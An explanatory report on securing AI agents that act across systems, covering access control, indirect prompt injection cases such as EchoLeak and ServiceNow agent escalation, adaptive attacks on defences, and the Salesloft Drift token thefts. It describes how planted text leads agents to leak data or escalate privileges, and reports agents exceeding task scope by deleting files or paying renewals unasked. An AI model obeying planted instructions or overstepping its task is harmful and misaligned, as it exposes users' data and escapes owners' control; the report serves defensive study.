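# Security of AI agents that take actions across multiple systems

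## What an agent may do, and how access is normally controlled

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. A tool is a function in another system that the agent can call, for example to query a database, edit a file or send an email. An agent with suitable tools can look up an order, pay a refund and write to the customer, whereas a chatbot answering a question about the refund only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. To let agents act in this way, organisations give them credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens that a system uses to recognise whoever makes a request.

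Agent security is largely about preventing actions that nobody authorised. An outsider can cause such an action by planting text where the agent will read it, an administrator can cause one by granting too much access, and an agent can take its task further than anyone intended. Engineers designed most of the controls against these actions before agents existed, for employees, who can ask when they are unsure, and for conventional programs, which follow steps a developer set. Agents fit neither description well. In joint guidance from 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe agents as systems that pursue underspecified objectives, make long-term plans and sometimes start other agents to handle part of the work.

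### One turn of the loop

An office agent might have connectors, the links that supply its tools, to a company's mail, customer database and payment service. An employee asks it to find out whether the company charged account 4417 twice in October and to refund any duplicate.

The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. It begins by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of standing instructions, tool descriptions, facts about the environment and, last, the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness sends the list to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call.

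In the office example, the model returns a request to search the mailbox for messages about account 4417. The request is text that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness, not the model, reads that text, calls the mail server and presents the agent's credential. The server checks the credential and returns the messages, and the harness appends them to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests the October charges from the database, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the prompt too. The model next requests an $80 refund, and the harness sends that request to the payment service. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the employee instead of another tool call.

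The customer's emails are now in the same prompt as the employee's instructions. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, because the agent may follow instructions planted in the emails. The loop also has no set length, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Once the conversation grows past a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list, so the prompt is not a complete record of what the agent has done. Protection also varies by tool. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands on the computer, inside a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

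### The vocabulary of access

When the mail server receives the agent's request, it has to check the agent's identity and privileges. Checking identity is called authentication, which NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device". Authorisation means the privileges that this identity holds, or the act of granting them. The mail server authenticates the office agent by checking its token. The payment service may authenticate the same agent and still refuse to let it change a customer's bank details, because its authorisation covers only refunds. Access control is the process of granting or denying each request based on authentication and authorisation.

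An organisation with many accounts can attach permissions to roles instead of writing them for each account, a model that NIST's glossary calls *role based access control*. The office agent might hold the role "billing support", which lets it read customer records and correct an address but not delete anything. Because the role describes a job, its permissions stay the same whether today's task is a refund or a change of address.

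Least privilege means granting only the access that the work requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users, so the principle applies to agents unchanged. An agent that handles refunds needs access to the billing mailbox but not the finance director's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives two examples of designs that violate the principle: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

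A network boundary controls which machines and internet destinations a program can reach. If the office agent's server can connect only to the mail system, the database and the payment service, the agent cannot upload the customer list to a file-sharing site, whatever credential it holds. The boundary does much less to stop the agent from emailing the list, because the company has deliberately allowed connections to the mail system.

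For a long time, organisations relied on a boundary of this sort around the whole company and gave anyone inside it broad access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted to move around the terminal. An attacker who gets through can then move freely from system to system. Under the alternative, zero trust, no request is trusted because of where it comes from. A decision point close to each resource checks identity, permission and the state of the requesting device before an enforcement point opens the connection. The customer database therefore checks a query from the office agent's server in the basement as strictly as one from a hotel network, and the agent's access to mail doesn't help it get access to payments.

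Finally, an audit log is a chronological record of what happened in a system. For the office agent, it might show that at 14:02 the agent's identity refunded $80 to account 4417. Such an entry helps an investigator afterwards, but it does not reverse the action. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that a delivered email or a paid deposit is hard to take back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that when somebody misuses a trusted agent, the log entries carry the agent's own identity, look legitimate and delay detection.

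### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

People apply the word "unauthorised" to agents in at least three senses, and the controls above deal well with only one of them.

An action is most clearly unauthorized when a technical rule forbids it. For example, if an employee's office agent tries to delete a customer record but its role does not include deletion, the database refuses. The refusal can be logged, and nobody has to interpret the employee's request to see that something went wrong. If the deletion succeeds anyway, the control is faulty or somebody has bypassed it.

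An agent's credential can also allow actions that its task does not include. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to go through an inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. The deleted emails are promotions, and the user loses nothing of value. The agent's technical permissions allow every deletion, but the user asked only for suggestions.

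To test for this, Zhang and colleagues write each task as a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the specific actions that fall outside it. An agent oversteps if it performs any of the listed actions, whether or not harm follows. The test environment leaves those actions technically possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks derive from documented cases of overstepping, and each puts some pressure on the agent to repeat it, so the figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use. It does show that agents with valid credentials commonly overstep under such pressure.

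*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives a more formal definition. An operation is overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something, such as a file or a network connection, or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. A plan that the agent never carries out does not count.

The same distinction appears in payments. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond OAuth* that a spending cap of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said to pay $100. OAuth, the standard by which websites let one program act on a user's account in another, makes it hard to limit an agent to what the user asked for. A user can grant permission to transfer money, but an ordinary grant cannot specify "transfer $100 to Bob". Finer permissions only partly solve this, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has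 yet to look up, as when a user asks it to pay a quarter of a bank balance. Sharma and colleagues reserve the word "authorisation" for what an agent may do on one particular task. This report calls that the agent's "task scope" and uses "authorisation" in NIST's broader sense.

Some actions break no rule and seem to fall within the request, but the owner would have stopped them if asked. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects requests with requirements that the user expects but never states. A user who asks an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" expects it to keep the only copy of a current project, and a user who asks it to forward a project thread to a new vendor expects it to leave out the internal comments on pricing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an example from system administration, in which an agent with the goal of maximising uptime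 disables security updates because they cause reboots.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 such scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The set included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the result is better evidence of how difficult these cases can be than of how often they arise.

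It is not always clear whether an agent has exceeded its task or gone against a wish its owner never stated. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a casual request to clean up a directory led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to delete all five files in it, including the only copy of the credentials for a live database. One could say that the task never covered that file, or that it did and the owner forgot to make an exception. Writing the exception down removes this ambiguity and also helps automated controls. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined automated checkers that approve or block an agent's proposed actions. Given only the original request, the checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions, largely because they had not been shown the rules that put those actions out of scope. When the researchers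 stated the rules, the checkers missed fewer such actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones, though the commercial products among them still approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions.

### The lapsing subscription

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, describes a case in which all the usual checks pass. A company has to process supplier invoices and could use an employee, a conventional program or an agent. The employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, then decides whether to submit it or raise a query. The program applies fixed validation rules and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. All three lead to the same payment on an approved invoice.

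Invoice processing depends on a document-signing service, and the company's subscription to it is about to expire. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and refers the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The program has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay.

Suppose the agent pays for the renewal with the same tool it uses for any invoice. The payment service authenticates the agent, whose role includes paying suppliers. The company already uses the vendor, and the amount is below the limit. The network boundary permits the connection because the agent needs it every day. The payment passes a zero-trust check of identity, device and permission, and its log entry looks much like the others around it. Yet the company has entered into a contract that nobody with the power to sign one has seen. OpenAI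 puts the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences, and permission for each component of a payment does not include permission for the commitment.

The agent had a reason to seek the renewal, since a lapse would have halted its work, but it should have asked a manager first. Many would have approved the renewal in seconds. The guide recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task (later sections cover credentials built for this) and requiring independent approval before any new commitment, so that routine invoices go through and renewals wait for a person.

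The remedy works only if some part of the system can distinguish a renewal from an invoice payment. If renewing requires a separate signing tool, ordinary access control is enough, because the company can withhold that tool or require approval before it is used. If the renewal reaches the payment service as one more transfer to a known vendor, little in the transfer itself distinguishes it from an invoice payment. The difference is in the preceding events, since an invoice payment follows an invoice and a matching purchase order, while the renewal follows a notice that a subscription is about to expire.

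A similar difficulty arises when each step is harmless on its own. The office agent may read customer records and may send email, and a company could have good reasons for both permissions. Together, they let the agent email the records to someone outside the company. Existing practice already makes some allowance for this. Under the zero-trust principles of Rose and colleagues, an access decision can take account of past behaviour and departures from usual patterns. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of what agents do. Judging behaviour is difficult, however, because it requires some idea of what a given task should look like. The centre also acknowledges that an agent may act differently on two identical prompts and that its logs are long, repetitive and hard to read. A limit on access is easier to state and test, and it holds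 regardless of how the agent came to make the request. Is it enough to control what an agent can reach, or must security also judge what the agent does over time?

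## How text written by outsiders becomes an agent's action

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The text can be in an email, a web page, a support ticket, a comment in a code file or a record that a tool returns. The attacker doesn't need an account on any of the systems involved, because the agent already has the credentials. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the instructions of the company that deployed it.

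### One prompt for everything

Suppose one of the emails the office agent retrieves about account 4417 contains a paragraph worded as an instruction to forward customer records to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the planted paragraph as parts of a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It estimates which token is likely to come next given everything before it, adds one and repeats the process. If the resulting tokens spell out a request to send an email, the harness sends the email.

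The model receives commands and information as a single sequence of tokens, and no step in its computation separates the two. Even the role labels that the harness attaches are tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow instructions under one label than under another, but this learned tendency can fail on wording unlike anything in the training examples.

The agent also cannot ignore what it reads. The customer's email is useful because it changes what the agent does next. If the customer writes that the second charge appeared on 14 October, for example, the agent should look at that date. Many of the texts that agents handle, such as support tickets, are also requests, and an agent that refused to act on any request in a ticket could not do support work. To separate the legitimate request from the planted one, the model has to judge what the text means and whether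 its writer is entitled to make the request.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, such as a name, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead and change what the command does. This can expose or alter an entire database.

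Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The site sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats whatever fills the gap as a value, even if it looks like SQL.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection closely enough that many engineers expect a similar remedy. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In the article's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to approve it. A database has a built-in distinction between commands and values, which parameterised queries enforce. A language model only predicts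 the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

Developers have tried to add the distinction between instructions and data that models lack. They train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one, mark the data so that the model can recognise it, and run detectors over incoming text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variant of the confused deputy, which is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. On this view, engineers should limit what a deceived model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on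 the model's judgement. Some researchers have gone further, with designs such as CaMeL that separate data from instructions outside the model.

The history of SQL injection also shows why the problem is urgent. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites but before most of them had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Companies are now at a similar stage in adding language models to their products, but they have no remedy as complete as the parameterised query.

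### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can answer employees' questions using their organisation's own content. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot disclose some of that content by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click on anything.

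*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four conditions that together made the leak possible. An outsider could get text in front of Copilot by sending an email. Copilot had access to organisational content far beyond that email. It followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and it could trigger a request to an outside destination. In the researchers' controlled demonstration, Copilot retrieved other data and encoded it in such a request, which the attacker could observe.

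Three of these four conditions have ordinary uses. Companies want mail from strangers, an assistant needs to read internal documents to be of much help, and software routinely fetches things from the internet. The fourth, following instructions in retrieved text, is the only one that is a defect in itself, and it is the hardest to remove. Removing any one of the other three would also have stopped the attack.

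Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in the hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers, so the case is evidence only of what an attacker could have done. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both list the attack as requiring no privileges and no action from the user.

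Researchers demonstrated a similar combination, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can also read a user's Gmail account. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, not the user's machine, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers could have missed the data leaving. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Again, there was no evidence of actual victims.

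### Defences against a fixed list of attacks

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure this. It gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated systems and plants hostile instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

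AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and developers have often tested their defences on fixed sets of this kind. A real attacker can study the defence first and then write a new attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

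On AgentDojo itself, two of the defences worked far better against the benchmark's own attacks than against attacks adapted to them. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest of the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on that task. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's attacks, but above 95% for both defences with an automated search that adapted to the defence. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

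Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the expense. A criminal with a small budget might give up sooner. The team also tested different defences in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. The results do undermine the common practice of citing the low success rate of old attacks as proof that a defence is safe. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the same defence could be reported as stopping nearly all attacks or almost none, depending on whether the attacker was allowed to adapt to it.

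### A public competition

Competitions test agents against many human attackers who adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that leading agents widely violated policies in an early competition, and called for urgent attention before companies deployed them more broadly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later contest on indirect injection, with $40,000 in prizes. It covered 13 models and 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents calling tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen.

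In each scenario, the agent had a harmless task and the attacker controlled one piece of the content it read, such as a product review, a configuration file or an advertisement. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a second judge, working from written criteria, also checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to see only the final reply and seldom read the long record of tool calls.

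The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness was only weakly related to general capability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker who finds one needs much less work to attack the next target.

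These percentages depend heavily on the contest's rules. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. Other rules lowered the percentages. An attack usually did not count as a success if the agent took the harmful action but admitted it. Participants could also see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The lower figure of 3.2% also counts the attempts they did not submit.

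### Repeated exposure

A success rate of 0.5% may sound acceptable, but an agent that reads mail all day can meet many attacks. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.5% chance of success and an attacker makes *n* = 500 attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.995^500, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

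| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts to 1%, a developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 50,000, which is 250 times better than the best result in the competition. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so even an attacker with little money could make 500 attempts.

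The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but neither is true in practice. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) that Anthropic released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt were independent and had that same chance, at least one success in 200 attempts would be virtually certain. The measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

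Variation between tasks can produce such a gap. Suppose an agent does two kinds of work in equal amounts, and attacks succeed 1% of the time on the first kind and never on the second. The average rate is still 0.5%. But if an attacker makes 500 attempts at one task chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is only about 50%, because attacks on half of the tasks never succeed. For a company whose agent does the first kind of work, the chance is above 99%, which the company could not have inferred from the 0.5% average.

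Other departures from independence help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so the fiftieth may be much better than the first. Text that works on one company's agent may also well work on another's if both run the same model, in which case the second company faces an attack far more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt at 0.5%. In the competition, the number of successes for each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. The 92% is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small risks accumulate. A forecast for a particular agent would need to account for its tasks, its attackers and an estimate of how much those attackers learn.

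### What training has achieved

Developers have considerably reduced the rate at which injection attacks succeed by training models on such attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate malicious instructions, and trains its models to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that a model trained this way withstood 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the scores to distinguish between models.

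The gain was smaller on an outside test. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition described above, tested the model on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gemini's 8.5% in the competition was a rate per attempt, so it is not comparable.) If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The risk on this test fell by a factor of three or four.

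One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so the internal attacks may resemble those used in training. People wrote the outside attacks, and Gray Swan chose them from contests between attackers, which should make them harder than average. But they date from April 2026 or earlier, months before GPT-6 Astra's release, and were not written with that model in mind. Work by Nasr and colleagues suggests that attackers who could study the model would do better than an old collection does.

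The system card describes another test, in which an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised the test to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so the fall from 52% to zero is a substantial improvement, although the test covers only one narrow situation.

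Protection also differs between models from the same developer. According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. If GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% comes from the same indirect injection test, attacks succeed against Sol nearly 14 times as often as against Astra. The indirect score is the relevant one for an agent that reads outsiders' text. A company that switches models to save money could lose much of the protection gained through training without noticing.

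Anthropic also reported progress in September 2026, calling Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI and Anthropic both released successors in November, as described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attack tests have advanced too. The security vendor PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. These include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark had breached. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

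Even a very low attack success rate differs from the failure rate of a machine part, because attackers search for an input that works and then reuse it. A part that fails once in 500 uses fails more or less at random, and its owner can plan for that. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, compared with near certainty at the older model's 3.77%. Better training makes the search longer and more expensive, and many attackers will give up, but it does not separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does.

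David C therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to reconsider using a language model at all if they could not tolerate the result. For the office agent, the result depends on its permissions. If it can only read the billing mailbox and draft replies for an employee to send, a planted email may produce a misleading draft. If it can also query every customer's record, issue refunds and write to any address, the same email could cause it to leak data and lose money before anyone reads the summary.

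## How excess permission and misconfiguration spread one error across systems

Programs misused their authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers allowed it to write to any file in that directory.

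The directory also contained the billing records. A customer who had no permission to access the billing file, but had learned its name, gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let the compiler overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy found no obvious line of code to blame. The compiler could not reject all file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them. It could reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to add each new one to a list of forbidden names. The code was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then acted on two authorities, the customer's and its own, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a given file.

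The engineers first tried to fix the problem with a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

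### A deputy that takes instructions in prose

An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses credentials with many privileges to serve someone who has few. Suppose a trainee who may not see customers' bank details asks the office agent for the details on account 4417. The database checks the agent's credential, which covers every account, and returns the details, though the trainee has not planted any text or stolen a password.

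In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe an update agent that can write to files across a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and, in the same sentence, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions let it delete the logs even for someone outside the IT group that has that privilege.

An engineer could read the code of Hardy's compiler and find the one point where it misused its authority, which was where it accepted a file name, but an agent may pick up an instruction anywhere in the text it reads. Tymshare's first remedy, having the compiler declare whose authority it was using, also works poorly for agents. The compiler could do this because its code handled statistics and debugging output separately. An agent's model produces every request from one prompt that mixes the employee's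 words with those of outsiders, so it may misidentify whose instructions it is following.

Capabilities transfer better because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The trainee's request would come with access only to the records the trainee may see, and the database would reject requests for any others. A cruder version is to run the agent with the user's privileges. That stops the trainee, but not someone who plants text that the agent reads while a manager is using it, since the agent then has the manager's privileges.

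### Permissions that nobody looks at again

In the agencies' main scenario on privileges, an agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because each action appears to come from a trusted agent.

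The scenario is invented, so it can't show how often such incidents occur, but it helps separate the faults involved. The broad permissions granted at launch determined how far the attacker could get. Designers tend to grant agents broad permissions because they don't know in advance which steps a task will need, and it is easier to allow everything that any task might need. A purchasing agent that mostly reads quotes may have permission to amend contracts because one job in a hundred requires it, and an attacker who compromises the agent during any other job can amend contracts too.

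The organisation also never reviewed the grant after launch. Software can repeat this mistake on a smaller scale if it checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and reuses the result. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions to call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from the company's other agents, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

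A fresh check helps only if it can produce a different result. Repeating the check that the agent's role includes account changes will still return yes. The new check has to cover something that may have changed since start-up, such as whether the company still trusts the component, or something specific to the request, such as whether this ticket requires an account change.

An agent can also gain abilities that nobody granted it. According to OpenAI's guide for security managers, a connector that can only read data today may be able to write data, or to reach a new destination, after its next update. Because the company approved the connector by name, the approval formally still applies. OpenAI recommends recording what each connector is expected to do and keeping any new action switched off until the responsible person has reviewed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that some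 tools load new software packages while they run, so the company may be running code that nobody there has reviewed.

### Shared credentials and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Sharing a credential between agents defeats the purpose of giving each a narrow role. If one agent reads invoices, another issues refunds and a third updates suppliers' bank details, and all three use the same key, that key has to cover all three jobs. An attacker who takes over the invoice reader can then change the bank details and redirect suppliers' payments. The log shows a single identity for all three agents, and the company cannot revoke one agent's access without revoking the others'. OpenAI advises against shared and long-lived credentials and recommends short-lived ones limited to a task.

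Risk is similarly concentrated when one supplier holds credentials for many customers. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to collect sales leads from visitors. To pass the leads on, it held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, and at other services. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to take data from hundreds of companies.

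In its *Trust Center*, Drift's owner, Salesloft, traces the thefts to an intrusion months earlier. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded the contents of several repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

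From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Much of it came from support tickets, where people often paste passwords and keys when asking for help. The attacker searched the data for these secrets, which could give access to other systems that had no connection to Drift. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included security companies such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

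Because the stolen tokens were valid, the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) relates the case to what Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack calls "authorization sprawl", in which attackers move between systems using access already granted. Such attacks often go unnoticed because the account is allowed to make every request. In this case, however, Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. The attacker deleted records of the export jobs, but the underlying logs survived.

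On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security, did not mention the token theft. Google's first report, on 26 August, repeated Salesloft's view that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later Google corrected this after finding that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker held tokens for services including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

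Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, after replacing credentials, shortening sessions and reducing privileges. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. A company that had lost track of its connections could therefore have left one open after the repair.

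Some access limits did hold. The attacker could read only the Google mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found that one email account was exposed but its Salesforce data was untouched. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the thefts for Salesloft, found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application, which it confirmed was separate from Drift.

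None of this required deceiving Drift's language model. An agent that works across many systems needs a similar collection of tokens, and anyone who steals them can use them without interacting with the model.

### Default settings in ServiceNow's Now Assist

An agent with limited permissions can still cause serious harm if it can get a more powerful agent to act for it. Now Assist is a set of AI features from ServiceNow, whose software companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that Now Assist's default settings allowed this kind of escalation (The Hacker News, November 2025).

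Three defaults combined to connect agents to one another. The available language models supported "discovery", which lets an agent look for other agents to help with a task. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team, and publishing an agent also made it discoverable to the rest of its team. An administrator who published a ticket-sorting agent and a record-editing agent to the same channel had therefore connected the two, perhaps without realising it.

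Costello tested this with an account that could create tickets but could not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of its tickets. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with that ticket, the agent called the record-editing agent, and they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one with the planted instructions, where the low-privileged account could read them. In other tests, agents emailed the contents of records to an outside address and made the attacker's account an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in all these tests.

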